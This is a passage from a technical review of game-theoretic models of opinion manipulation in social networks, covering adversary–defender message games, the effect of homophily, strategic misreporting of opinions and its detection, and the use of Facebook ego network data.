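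Bayiz and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may explain why real misinformation affects some groups much more than others, but add that establishing a causal relation needs more theory and experiments. The run is weak evidence that the adversary exploits the network strategically, because it includes no comparison with an adversary that ignores the defender or always posts at its target. The settings also favour the adversary, which has to control one dimension while the defender has to control two, and is penalised a quarter as much for the same post.

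### Gathering people before moving them

The related model in *Competition of Influencers* (Galante, Garetto and Leonardi, 2024) gives an independent reason to expect this kind of plan. In it, an influencer publishes a fixed number of posts and may express a different opinion in each. Whether a post reaches someone depends on the distance between the opinion in the post and that person's own. People whom a post misses drift back towards their initial view. Ordinary people do not talk to each other.

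The simplest version has two groups of people, and a post reaches a group only if it lies within a distance w of that group's opinion. Galante and colleagues can compute the best sequence of posts for this version, to within the resolution of their opinion grid, and compare it with the sequence chosen by a *greedy* influencer, who picks the most effective next post each time. In their examples, the influencer wants everyone's opinion to be 1, the groups start at 0.005 and 0.995, and w is 0.1.

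When both groups tend to return to an initial view of 0.5, the greedy influencer concentrates on the nearer group, then alternates between the two. The best plan targets the distant group first, merges it with the nearer one after about ten posts, and then moves them together. It reaches the same final state as the greedy plan with far fewer posts. When the groups' initial views are their starting opinions, the greedy influencer keeps the nearer group at 0.995, while the best plan lets it drift from that value for a while and ends with a higher average. When w exceeds 0.5, the two plans are the same in almost all cases.

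Galante and colleagues build a two-player game on this finding. One influencer wants opinions at 0 and the other at 1, and each chooses in advance how many posts to spend on a more moderate opinion before switching to its target. With two equal groups at 0.25 and 0.75, five posts each and w = 0.7, identical influencers always spend the same number of posts on moderation at equilibrium, from one to five depending on the population. Both stay moderate longer when people are harder to influence. When the influencers differ in how far they are willing to moderate, some populations have no pure equilibrium.

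In the synthetic run the adversary also starts near people's current opinions before pulling them away, but it joins an existing cluster instead of merging distant groups. The method of Bayiz and colleagues might not find a merging plan even if it were better. Such a plan does worse at first, so only a player who looks far enough ahead would choose it, and they do not report the planning horizon H. Their method also starts from the guess that both players will repeat their last message, which is far from a plan that changes the message halfway through.

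## How homophily changes the outcome

In the message game, homophily means that people mostly see posts close to their own opinions and mostly pass them on to others who think alike. The players cannot change this, but they choose where to post, so homophily also affects which posts are worth making. Bayiz and colleagues study its effect by solving the game for different values of the kernel width σ.

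### What σ measures

σ is the width of the interaction kernel, so a larger σ means less homophily, even though σ is called the "homophily coefficient". With the bell-shaped kernel from the previous section, two people whose opinions are one unit apart interact with a probability of less than 1% at σ = 0.32, 61% at σ = 1 and 99.5% at σ = 10. At σ = 0.1 the network consists of tight local groups, and at σ = 10 almost everyone interacts equally with everyone else.

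This kernel depends only on the ratio of opinion distance to σ, so a "moderate" σ is moderate relative to how far people disagree. If all opinions were twice as far apart, a network with σ = 2 would look just like the present one with σ = 1. The same feed could therefore connect nearly everybody on an issue that hardly divides the town and keep the two sides apart on the question of the bypass.

### The sweep over σ

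For each σ, Bayiz and colleagues measure the average distance from the final opinions to the defender's goal (the initial opinions) and to the adversary's goal. The adversary gains most at middle values of σ and little at either end, both on the synthetic network of 3,000 people and on a Facebook network of 4,038.

They also record the bimodality coefficient of the final opinions, which their algorithm uses to decide when to split a cluster. A high value suggests that opinions have separated into two groups.

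On the synthetic network, the coefficient first rises with σ, as the adversary attracts only part of the population. Beyond a threshold it falls, because the adversary attracts most people and opinions form a single peak around its target. As σ rises further, the adversary gradually loses influence and opinions return to where they started. Bayiz and colleagues call the change at the threshold a phase transition.

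The coefficient is hard to interpret without the two distances. It equals 1 for any population split between exactly two points, whether 50 to 50 or 99 to 1. It can also be low whether the adversary has won nearly everyone or no one.

On the Facebook network, both players' costs fluctuate as σ changes. Bayiz and colleagues attribute this to their method, which finds only local, linearised solutions. That is plausible, since such a method could find a good plan at one value of σ and a poor one at the next. But they don't report the number of runs or error bars, so chance differences between runs could also explain the fluctuations. The middle peak appeared in simulations, and nobody has proved that it must occur.

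### Checking the explanation against the equations

Bayiz and colleagues argue that the network is resilient at small σ because low connectivity interrupts message passing, and at large σ because the network is so symmetrical that the players' messages cancel wherever they start.

The following table applies this to one person, whose opinion is 0.5 from the adversary's post and 1.5 from the defender's. The last two columns give the direct evidence in the adversary's favour, first when both messages fade at rate κ = 1, then when the adversary's fades at 0.5.

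| σ | Chance of seeing the adversary's post | Chance of seeing the defender's post | Evidence for the adversary, equal fading | Evidence for the adversary, slower fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

With equal fading, the equations produce the middle peak. The person sees neither post at σ = 0.1 and both at σ = 10, so being closer gives the adversary a substantial gain only at intermediate values of σ.

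The explanation for small σ needs correcting. Each row of W sums to 1 at every σ, so people always pass on the same share α of what they receive. With a narrow kernel, messages still circulate, but they stay among people who already agree with them, so the adversary can reach a group only with posts close to its current opinion.

To estimate this limit, suppose that a cluster shares one opinion and moves straight towards the adversary's post, that the defender does not interfere, and that only the first showing of the post counts. With the settings of the synthetic run, a post at distance d moves the cluster by about 0.71 × d × exp(−d²/2σ²) in one round. This shift is largest at d = σ, where it equals 0.43σ. Since people keep 30% of their weight on their initial opinions, the cluster comes to rest about one σ from where it started. The adversary can therefore hold the cluster about 0.1 from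 its initial opinion at σ = 0.1, and about 1 from it at σ = 1.

The explanation for large σ holds only if the two messages fade at the same rate, but Bayiz and colleagues say they let the rates differ and do not report the values. In the last column of the table, the adversary keeps more than half of its peak advantage even at σ = 10. When everyone sees everything, the rates of 0.5 and 1 give each person total evidence of −1.37 after sharing. With the adversary posting at −1 and the defender at 0, someone who starts at 0 would end at about −0.49, and the rest of the population would shift in the same way.

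If the defender's message lasted longer, opinions would instead cluster near the defender's post, which the defender does not want either. Since opinions in the sweep return to their initial values at large σ, the two messages probably faded at equal or similar rates in those runs. A fully mixed network therefore protects the defender in this model only when the two messages are evenly matched, and not when people forget the correction sooner than the rumour.

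### The same question in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

In *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020) study which networks give an adversary the most power when people follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Everyone starts with opinion 0. The adversary then changes the initial opinions, whose squares can sum to at most R², and people average their own initial opinion with their neighbors' opinions. Each person gives their own initial opinion a weight of 1, and each tie has the same weight in both directions.

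The adversary wants discord, so the target is not a particular opinion. One measure of discord is *disagreement*, the sum over all ties of the squared difference between the two people's opinions, multiplied by the weight of the tie. Another adds *polarisation*, the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the most an adversary can achieve on the combined measure is

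R²/(1 + λ₂),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian. It is small when the network has two large parts with little weight between them. The adversary's best plan is then to plant high opinions on one side of the gap and low ones on the other. For a given total weight of ties, the network that limits the adversary most is the complete one with equal weights.

For disagreement alone, the limit is R² times the largest value of λ/(1 + λ)² over all the eigenvalues λ. This expression peaks at 1/4, when λ = 1. The two measures can therefore give different answers about homophily. For example, suppose 100 people are in two equal groups and each person gives a total weight of 10 to others. The share each person gives to a group is split evenly among its other members.

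| Share of tie weight within a person's own group | λ₂ | Most polarisation plus disagreement | Most disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.09 R² | 0.08 R² |
| 90% | 2 | 0.33 R² | 0.22 R² |
| 95% | 1 | 0.50 R² | 0.25 R² |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.83 R² | 0.14 R² |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 R² | 0.08 R² |

Every increase in homophily helps the adversary on the combined measure. Disagreement alone is highest at 95% homophily. At lower levels, contact between the groups evens out much of the difference in their opinions, while at higher levels few ties remain between people who could disagree.

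The peak disappears if elections repeat indefinitely, with the final opinions after each one becoming the initial opinions before the next. The most total disagreement the adversary can cause is then R²/(2 + λ₂), which again grows steadily with segregation. In a nearly divided town, each election produces little disagreement, but the division lasts for many elections.

An adversary who only wants to push opinions as far as possible from 0 does equally well on every network, because its best plan is to plant the same small opinion in everyone, which averaging leaves unchanged. Of the four goals, this is the closest to the adversary's goal in the message game, where network structure does matter. The results differ because Gaitonde and colleagues let the adversary plant an opinion in anyone, whereas the adversary of Bayiz and colleagues has to get its post seen, and homophily determines who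 sees it.

A real adversary may know less than either model assumes. The review *Opinion dynamics* describes a 2023 study by Tu and colleagues in which an attacker knows who is connected to whom but not what anyone thinks. The attacker can still sow discord in the Friedkin–Johnsen model by finding influential people, even where polarisation is initially low.

### Homophily and speed

A campaign with a polling day also cares how quickly opinions move between groups. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, study random networks of equal-sized groups, where h is the expected share of a person's ties that stay within the group. When there are many groups, the time that DeGroot averaging takes to come close to consensus is proportional to

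log n / log(1/h),

where n is the number of people. Raising h from 90% to 99% makes consensus about ten times slower. More friends do not help if the proportions stay the same. Someone with nine friends inside the group and one outside takes 10% of their opinion from outside, and so does someone with eighteen and two.

Homophily has almost no effect on the average length of the shortest path between two people, because it changes who is close to whom but not how many people a chain of a given length can reach. When everybody forwards news to all their contacts, its speed therefore depends on the number of ties, and it crosses a segregated town about as quickly as a mixed one.

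Golub and Jackson checked these predictions on friendship networks from 84 American schools. They left out two in which consensus took thousands of rounds. In the other 82, homophily by grade, gender and race together explained about 54% of the variation in the speed of averaging. They calculated this speed from the real friendship networks and did not test whether pupils change their minds this way.

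Messages in the influence game spread fast, but the process is more like averaging than like everyone forwarding a piece of news. People pass on only a share α of what they receive and divide their attention among their contacts, so a message fades before it can reach a distant group through a long chain of people.

### Models in which separation protects or harms

Separation can help when it keeps users apart from attackers. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulates accounts that repost items from short news feeds. Fake accounts add worthless items that look at least as attractive as real ones. Truong and colleagues published a later version of this work in 2024 as *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*.

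In simulations on networks of 10,000 accounts, run 20 times for each setting, the average quality of what people share falls sharply once they follow about 1% of the fake accounts. The harm grows as ties between people and fake accounts increase, then levels off, rather than peaking at an intermediate number of ties.

Lou and colleagues also have the fake accounts target the most-followed humans. Below the 1% level, this does slightly more damage than gaining followers at random. Above that level it does less, because the worthless items pile up in the feeds of a few popular accounts and miss many ordinary ones. The model includes neither opinions nor a defender, so it describes how these items spread but not whether anyone believes them.

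*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about separation. It models two groups in an institution whose members become more likely to do harm when others do. Suppose one group would produce 0.5 new harmful acts for each existing one on its own, and the other 1.3. If influence flows equally within and between the groups, the combined figure is 0.9 and harm dies out. If 80% of influence stays within each group, the figure is about 1.08 and harm spreads, because the first group does less to restrain the second. In this model, every increase in homophily makes the institution less safe.

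*The impact of behavioral homophily and conformity on epidemic spreading in networks* (2026) studies people who meet in groups during an epidemic and tend to conform to the group's behaviour. Some are inclined to take precautions and others are not. When the careless people are more influential, the disease spreads least easily at intermediate homophily. This is because most groups follow their careless members when there is no homophily, while too much homophily means careless people are rarely in a group where a careful majority would make them take precautions.

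Homophily also changes what the players say. *Impact of Confirmation Bias on Competitive Information Spread in Social Networks* (Mao, Akyol and Hovakimyan, 2021) studies a zero-sum game between two information sources, one trying to move opinions towards 1 and the other towards 0. Each source chooses the opinion it states, and a person gives that source weight β − γ × (distance between the stated opinion and their own). People otherwise follow a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies.

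If γ is 0, or if everyone's initial opinion is 1/2, one source states 0 and the other states 1. Otherwise one of them may move towards the centre, but never both. Suppose a single resident starts at 0.2 and listens only to the sources, with β = γ = 1/4. The source on the low side stays at 0. If its rival states 1, the resident ends up at 0.200. The rival does best by stating 0.71, which brings the resident to 0.227. The source that starts further from its audience has to moderate, much as the adversary in the synthetic run posts close to a cluster before pulling it away.

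Homophily can also change which people are best to target. *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations* (2025) simulates 1,000 people whom a planner pays to adopt a new behaviour, and looks for the cheapest way to reach 90% adoption. Among strategies that use only people's preferences, paying the most willing works when homophily is low. In more segregated networks, paying people at random is better if resistance is high, and paying the resistant is better if the population is fairly willing on average.

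### Changing who sees whom

Platforms can change homophily by changing what they recommend. Bayiz and colleagues warn that an adjustment in the wrong direction can help the adversary, and the table above shows roughly how much. With equal fading, widening the kernel from σ = 0.32 to 1 nearly doubles the evidence in the adversary's favour, from 0.47 to 0.88, but widening it from 3 to 10 cuts the evidence from 0.16 to 0.02. A platform that started with σ below the peak would have to pass through the peak to reach the safe region beyond it.

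In the Friedkin–Johnsen example, more contact between the groups always lowers the sum of polarisation and disagreement. But lowering the share of ties within groups from 99% to 95% nearly doubles the disagreement an adversary can cause in a single round, from 0.14 R² to 0.25 R².

Gaitonde and colleagues also consider people who form their opinions on one network and meet on another. Suppose 100 people belong to two online groups of 50 with no ties between the groups, while offline everyone has a tie of weight 1 to each member of the other group. The adversary can then cause offline disagreement of 100 R², compared with at most R²/4 when opinions form on the network where people meet. A feed that separates neighbours by opinion could therefore cause more offline disagreement than we would detect by measuring disagreement online.

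*Modeling communication asymmetry and content personalization in online social networks* (Galante, Vassio and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that shows users posts from influencers who are popular and close to their opinions, then counts the users' likes towards the influencers' popularity. In this model, strict personalisation makes opinions more radical, creates echo chambers and favours influencers with a structural advantage. Loosening it weakens the feedback between popularity and exposure. The message game leaves out this benefit because its players do not gain popularity.

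Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, look for new ties that flip the majority by moving the median opinion past a threshold. In their setup, opinions change according to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and people give equal weight to every account they follow, so following a new account reduces the weight of the others. Finding the smallest set of ties that flips the majority is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently, so they use approximate methods that connect people on the wrong side of the threshold to people who already hold the desired opinion.

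People who follow few accounts are the easiest to tip. Suppose θ = 1/2, the threshold is 0.5, and a resident at 0.4 follows one account, also at 0.4. One new tie to an account that stays at 1 lifts the resident to 0.55. If the resident already follows nine accounts at 0.4, it takes five such ties to cross the threshold.

Biondi and colleagues reversed the majority on real networks, with opinions estimated from data, by increasing the number of ties by at most 27%. On Polblogs, a network of American political blogs, an increase of about 11% was enough, and every method they tried that changed individuals instead of ties failed. They assume that users accept every recommended tie, so a real platform would need to make more recommendations than these figures suggest.

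Gaitonde and colleagues prefer a defence that leaves the network alone, because they think it unrealistic to change a real network much. Their defender divides a fixed amount of protection to make some people harder to influence, for instance by teaching them to recognise fake news. The best division solves a convex program, so a computer can find it efficiently. The defender needs a map of the network but doesn't have to decide how much homophily is safe.

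Whether a platform should mix its users more depends largely on how the adversary reaches them. If the adversary relies on the feed to spread its posts, a little more mixing can give it access to groups it could not reach before. If it can already reach anyone, through advertising or fake accounts in every group, more mixing gives it little new access and lets people's contacts in other groups dilute its influence.

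## Network members who misreport their opinions

In most of the games so far, the players are outside the network, but a town's keenest campaigners are often residents. Someone who mildly opposes the bypass might tell neighbours that it would ruin the town, hoping to shift their opinions partway towards opposition. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026) studies a network in which any subset of members can exaggerate or lie in this way, possibly with conflicting aims. Each member can falsify only their own initial opinion, whereas the adversary of Gaitonde and colleagues can change anyone's.

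### The misreporting game

In the first phase of the game, each strategic member privately picks a report f_i to replace their true initial opinion x_i(0), while honest members report the truth. The Friedkin–Johnsen process then runs on the reports as if they were true, so the final opinions are x = Vf.

Each tie has the same weight w_ij in both directions, and a person's tie weights need not sum to 1. As in Ghaderi and Srikant's version of the model, person i also puts weight K_i on their own initial opinion, so their stubbornness is θ_i = K_i/(K_i + total tie weight). Jalan and Papachristou write K_i as α_i/(1 − α_i) and call α_i susceptibility, although a higher α_i makes a person harder to persuade.

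Up to a constant factor, each member wants to minimise

K_i (x_i − x_i(0))² + Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)².

Each member's cost function is the one that makes the Friedkin–Johnsen update a best response, and it contains the member's true initial opinion. It has no separate penalty for misreporting, so a misreport raises a member's cost only through its effect on the final opinions.

A network member can gain by lying about their opinion, even though everyone in the honest process already makes a best response. That response takes the neighbours' opinions as given, whereas a strategic member allows for how the neighbours will react. A lone liar therefore acts as a Stackelberg leader.

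| Who misreports | Reports | Final opinions | Person 1's cost | Person 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Person 1 | 1.20, 0 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Both | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Each person gains by lying whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had told the truth. (Jalan and Papachristou work through the same example for a general tie weight, but their formulas for the second report and for the costs each contain a sign error, which the table corrects.)

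### The equilibrium as a system of linear equations

If person i raises their report by one unit, their own final opinion rises by V_ii and person j's rises by V_ji. Setting the derivative of i's cost to zero and dividing by V_ii gives

K_i (x_i − x_i(0)) + Σ_j w_ij (1 − h_ji)(x_i − x_j) = 0, where h_ji = V_ji/V_ii.

h_ji is the probability that the random walk starting at j visits i before it stops. Final opinions are linear in the reports, so the strategic members' conditions form a system of linear equations, with one equation and one unknown report per strategic member.

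Jalan and Papachristou correctly describe the Nash equilibrium as unique in their conclusion, although their theorem describes the equilibria "if any exist". The equation above is the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen condition with the true initial opinion, except that person i gives neighbour j the weight w_ij(1 − h_ji) instead of w_ij. The equilibrium is therefore the outcome of another Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each strategic member is more stubborn than in the original. As long as everyone puts some weight on their initial opinion, that model has exactly one set of final opinions, and these determine the reports because V can be inverted.

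It follows that final opinions always stay within the range of the true initial opinions, even when the reports lie outside it. The size of each lie is

f_i − x_i(0) = (1/K_i) Σ_j w_ij h_ji (x_i − x_j).

Members exaggerate their opinions away from those of neighbours they disagree with. They exaggerate more if they can easily influence those neighbours, and they have no reason to misreport if they influence nobody.

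### Measuring the damage

Jalan and Papachristou compare the final opinions with those of the honest process on three measures. They define polarisation (spread around the average opinion) and disagreement (differences between connected members) as Gaitonde and colleagues do. The third measure, the *price of misreporting*, is the members' total cost at the equilibrium with misreporting divided by their total cost when everyone is honest. In the two-person example it is 0.625/0.444, or about 1.41, and polarisation and disagreement both rise by a factor of 2.25.

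This ratio could in principle fall below 1 because, unlike the price of anarchy and the price of competition, it does not compare the equilibrium with the best possible outcome. At least when everyone has the same K, however, it cannot fall below 8/9, because the 9/8 bound of Bindel and colleagues implies that the lowest possible cost is at least 8/9 of the honest cost.

### An upper bound that fails for self-trusting people

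For the case where everyone misreports and has the same K, Jalan and Papachristou give an upper bound on the price of misreporting,

(λ_n + 4K)(λ_n + K)²/K⁵,

where λ_n is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. When K is large this is close to 4/K², which goes to zero, so the bound must eventually drop below 8/9 and become false. The two-person network, where λ_n is 2, shows how soon this can happen.

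| α | K | Printed upper bound | Actual price of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 4,410 | 2.33 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 54 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.08 | 1.02 |

The bound fails here once α exceeds about 0.77. The actual price approaches 1 as K grows, which makes sense because people who mostly trust themselves have little influence on one another and little to gain from lying.

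The proof's lower bound on the honest cost is wrong. The proof splits the initial opinions into eigenvectors of the Laplacian and assigns the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ a cost of K²/(λ + K) per unit of squared opinion, but the paper's own matrix gives Kλ/(λ + K). The two expressions agree only when λ = K. When K > λ, the printed one overstates the honest cost, which makes the price too low because the honest cost is its denominator. For example, if everyone starts with the same opinion, λ = 0 and the honest cost is zero, but the printed expression equals K.

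The proof also fails at a second step, where it uses a shortcut formula for the reports when everyone lies. In the two-person example, this formula gives final opinions of 0.67 and 0, but the solution to the equilibrium equations is 0.75 and 0.25.

The bound can therefore hold only up to some value of K, which is higher on networks with a larger λ_n. This limit is about 3.3 in the two-person network. On a network with λ_n = 100, which requires someone with at least 50 ties of weight 1, the bound stays above 8/9 until K reaches about 20. At K = 1 on this network, the bound is about a million. It may well be true, but it is too loose to be useful, and the proof does not establish it. Jalan and Papachristou also rely on the bound when they suggest that platforms reduce the visibility of hubs. A better argument for their suggestion is that, on a large star with K = 1 where the followers start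 at 0 and the hub at 1, polarisation and disagreement nearly quadruple if only the hub lies.

### Experiments on Twitter, Reddit and political blogs

Jalan and Papachristou computed equilibria on three real networks:

| Network | Members | Ties | Initial opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, debate on the 2013 Delhi assembly elections | 548 | 3,638 | Sentiment analysis of posts |
| Reddit, users of the r/politics forum | 556 | 8,969 | Sentiment analysis of posts |
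| American political blogs | 1,490 | 16,178 | −1 for liberal, +1 for conservative |

The ties come from real data, and so do the opinions, but the lying is simulated. Nobody in these networks was observed misreporting anything.

In one set of runs, the members who misreported their opinions were the 1% to 10% with the highest eigenvector centrality. Jalan and Papachristou report that misreporting by even 1% of members, about five people in the Twitter network or fifteen blogs in the blog network, can change the outcome by several orders of magnitude.

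An effect of that size is hard to get from their equilibrium equations unless K is close to zero. In a perfectly mixed network with K = 1 and the same number of members and average number of ties as the Twitter network, if everyone lies, each person exaggerates by about 2% and polarisation rises by about 5%. Real networks have hubs, whose lies matter more, but even the star above only reaches a factor of four. The ratio can be much larger when K is tiny, because the honest opinions then nearly coincide. With K = 0.01 in the two-person example, lying widens the gap from 0.005 to 0.34 and multiplies polarisation by about 4,500. Someone should reproduce the 1% result before a platform relies on it.

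The effect of self-weight fits the theory better. Polarisation, disagreement and the price of misreporting, each relative to the honest outcome, tend to fall as people give more weight to their own opinions, except near K = 0.4 (α of about 0.3).

In another set of runs, the more central half of the members lied. On Reddit, honest final opinions predicted the liars' final opinions well, with an R² of 0.78 at K = 1/3 and 0.94 at K = 1. On the blogs, R² was 0.18 at K = 1/3 and 0.74 at K = 1, and on Twitter it stayed below 0.25. Liberal blogs changed more than conservative ones. More central blogs ended with stronger opinions, but this did not happen on Twitter or Reddit, so centrality does not reliably predict who can manipulate a network.

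Adding strategic members sometimes lowered disagreement, which Jalan and Papachristou attributed to liars counterbalancing one another. Disagreement can also fall with a single liar. For example, four people stand in a line with K = 1, ties of weight 1 and initial opinions 0, 2, 1 and 9. If everyone is honest, their opinions settle at 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a total disagreement of 11. If only the second person lies, their best report is 2.13, which draws the first person upwards. The first person is the easiest to move because they hear nobody else. The lie also brings the second person closer to the third, and total disagreement falls to about 10.9.

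### Detecting manipulation and naming the liars

A platform sees members' final opinions but not their initial ones. Jalan and Papachristou start by inverting the model. If the platform knows the ties and everyone's self-weight, it can multiply the final opinions by the inverse of V to recover every reported initial opinion exactly. The platform cannot tell from the reports alone who lied, so it also needs some idea of what truthful reports would look like.

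Their first method tests only whether any manipulation has occurred. It uses a one-sample t-test to compare the average of the reconstructed reports with a historical average. In their experiments, at the 5% significance level, the test rarely detected manipulation when everyone was honest and rarely missed actual manipulation. For the blogs, where opinions can only be −1 or +1, they recommend a chi-squared test instead.

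The t-test checks only the average, so it can miss misreports that cancel out. In the two-person example, the reports 1.25 and −0.25 have the same average as the true opinions, so the test would not expose them with any amount of data on such pairs. The test can also give false alarms, because a real change of opinion across the town would shift the average and look like manipulation.

The second method is meant to identify which members lied. It assumes that true initial opinions are a linear function of known features of each member, such as their position in the network or their community. A robust regression called Torrent fits this function while setting aside the members who fit worst. The platform then flags the members whose reports are furthest from the fitted values. The platform has to decide in advance how many members to flag, so it needs to know the number of liars.

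Jalan and Papachristou tested this with a randomly chosen 5% to 20% of members lying. They report a low error in the recovered opinions and a high balanced accuracy, which averages the share of liars caught and the share of honest members cleared. On Twitter and Reddit, the features were 128 numbers per person, computed from the network. On the blogs, the only feature was which community a blog belonged to. The blogs are an easy test because their true opinions are −1 for one side and +1 for the other, so any other value reveals a liar.

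The method also has a theoretical guarantee, but only for small groups of liars. For two communities, the paper states that the method finds every liar if the number of liars is less than 1/17 the size of the larger community. The argument holds only if the limit is based on the smaller community instead, because if everyone in a tiny community told the same lie, the regression would treat the lie as that community's normal opinion. Jalan and Papachristou put the limit for the blogs at nine liars, although their formula gives at least 43. The experiments had 75 or more lying blogs, which exceeds both limits.

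### Speaking differently in different places

*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a platform or council that merges several channels, such as an online portal and a town-hall meeting. The platform or council gives each channel a share of its attention, and DeGroot averaging then produces a single consensus. Each member wants this consensus to be close to their true opinion and can post a different report on each channel, just as people often say one thing under their own name and another on an anonymous forum. Unlike in the misreporting game above, lying carries a direct penalty of c/2 times the squared distance between the report and the true opinion, where c depends on the person and the channel.

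A member's *leverage* on a channel is the weight of their report there in the consensus. Their *manipulability* is leverage squared divided by c, added up over the channels. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and that lying shifts the consensus by

Σ_i M_i (x_i(0) − honest consensus) / (1 + Σ_i M_i),

where M_i is person i's manipulability. The sum is large only if the people who can manipulate the outcome are also the people with unusual opinions.

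Suppose four residents have equal leverage on one channel. Three hold opinion 0 and one holds opinion 1. If they all report honestly, the consensus is 0.25. If the penalty for lying is c = 1 for everyone, all four exaggerate but the consensus stays at 0.25. If the dissenter's penalty is a tenth as large, the dissenter reports 2.29 and the consensus rises to 0.48. Lowering the penalty for a resident whose opinion was already 0.25 would have had no effect.

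Adding a channel usually weakens liars at first. Manipulability depends on the square of a person's leverage on each channel, so someone whose leverage is split evenly between two channels with the same penalty for lying is half as manipulable. In one of the paper's numerical examples, six people use a channel on which the consensus is off by 0.174. Giving a second channel 22% of the attention reduces the error to 0.143, even though the penalty for lying there is even lower for the most extreme member. Above about 44%, the error is larger than with the first channel alone, and it reaches 0.441 when the second channel gets all the attention. A new channel can also increase the error from the start if extreme members are much more central on it.

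Comparing a member's reports across channels also helps detect misreporting. In equilibrium, a member's reports on two channels differ in proportion to the member's distance from the consensus, so the most inconsistent members are those who are both far from the consensus and able to move it. A platform could look for these members without knowing anyone's true opinion or the number of liars, which the regression method requires. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti support this with proofs and small numerical examples but have not tested it on real accounts.

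### Listeners who expect exaggeration

In both games, people take the reports they average at face value, but real listeners often discount what a known campaigner says. In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics*, Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026) let each person broadcast one message to an audience they want to win over to their own opinion. If each listener gives the speaker an effective weight of 0.05, the speaker would like listeners to believe that their opinion is 20 times as strong as it really is.

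Speakers with less influence therefore exaggerate more, the opposite of what happens in the other two games. The difference arises because a message here neither changes the speaker's own opinion nor incurs a penalty. In Jalan and Papachristou's game, a lie moves the liar's own final opinion, which widens the gap between liar and neighbour in the two-person example. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's game, lying incurs a direct penalty. In both of those games, a lie is therefore worth telling only if others will respond.

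If listeners are naive, speakers exaggerate until they reach the end of the scale. If listeners know the speakers' incentives and interpret messages accordingly, no speaker can credibly reveal an exact opinion. Munif and colleagues prove that listeners then learn only a range in which the opinion lies. When the incentive to exaggerate is strong, there are only two ranges, so listeners can tell whether a resident is for or against the road but not how strongly.

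## Tests on Facebook ego networks and against human behaviour

Running an influence game on a real friendship network shows whether the method can handle thousands of unevenly connected people and how much the result depends on the network's shape. It does not test whether friends change each other's minds as the model assumes, which would require data on people's opinions before and after they talked. Most of the games in the preceding sections have not been tested against such data.

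### The Facebook ego networks

An *ego network* is the set of friendships among one person's friends, and that person is the *ego*. In *Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks*, McAuley and Leskovec wanted a program that would sort a user's friends into circles such as relatives or teammates. To get correct answers for testing it, they wrote a Facebook app and asked ten users to sort their friends by hand. The resulting ten ego networks contained 4,039 users and 193 circles, about 19 per ego. The average circle had 22 friends, and typical circles were students of the same university or members of a sports team.

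The public version of the data, *Social circles* from Stanford's SNAP collection, joins the ten networks together and adds the egos, each tied to all of their friends. It has 4,039 people and 88,234 ties, or about 44 ties per person. Only about 1% of all possible pairs are friends, but on average 61% of the pairs among a person's own friends are friends with each other. Any two people are at most eight steps apart.

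Some of this structure comes from the way the data were collected. The app recorded friendships within each ego's list of friends, so a friendship between people on different egos' lists is missing unless some list contains them both. The network therefore looks more divided than the real one was. In the Friedkin–Johnsen setting of Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, adding ties never increases the polarisation and disagreement an adversary can cause, so missing ties can only make a network look easier to polarise than it is. The collection method also makes the egos hubs, with roughly 400 friends each, so a player who targeted the best-connected people would tend to pick those who had taken the survey.

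The data contain no opinions on any issue. The profiles included political affiliation, but SNAP replaced the labels with codes. Researchers can see that two people list the same affiliation but not which one it is, so they cannot place anyone on a left-right scale.

### How the message game used the data

Bayiz and colleagues needed a two-dimensional initial opinion for each person, so they drew the network with the Fruchterman–Reingold algorithm, a standard method for drawing graphs, and used each person's position in the drawing. According to the documentation of one common version, NetworkX's *spring_layout*, the algorithm treats ties as springs that hold people close and makes all people repel one another. It moves them until the forces nearly balance, then rescales the drawing.

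The drawing places people with many friends in common close together, so their positions reflect the network much more than their opinions. Two classmates with opposite views on the bypass would probably appear side by side. The missing ties also push the ten friend lists apart, so the "opinion clusters" partly reflect who took the survey.

The axes have no meaning either. The adversary's target in the Facebook run is the point (0, −1.5). Turning the drawing upside down would not change any friendships, but the adversary would then target the people on the opposite side.

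Once the drawing is made, the model computes W from opinions alone, without using the friendships. Bayiz and colleagues may also use the friendships to form the initial clusters, but the weights between clusters still come only from positions. If their published code follows the paper's equations, the friendships act only through the layout. With the bell-shaped kernel used earlier and the run's σ of 0.32, two strangers who are 0.1 apart in the drawing have a 95% chance of interacting, while two friends who are one unit apart have a chance of less than 1%. A person with 400 friends and a person with four get almost the same row of W if the layout algorithm puts them in the same place.

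The run is therefore a test on 4,038 points arranged in realistic clumps, not a test of influence between actual Facebook friends. The dataset has 4,039 people, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Settings and outcome of the Facebook run

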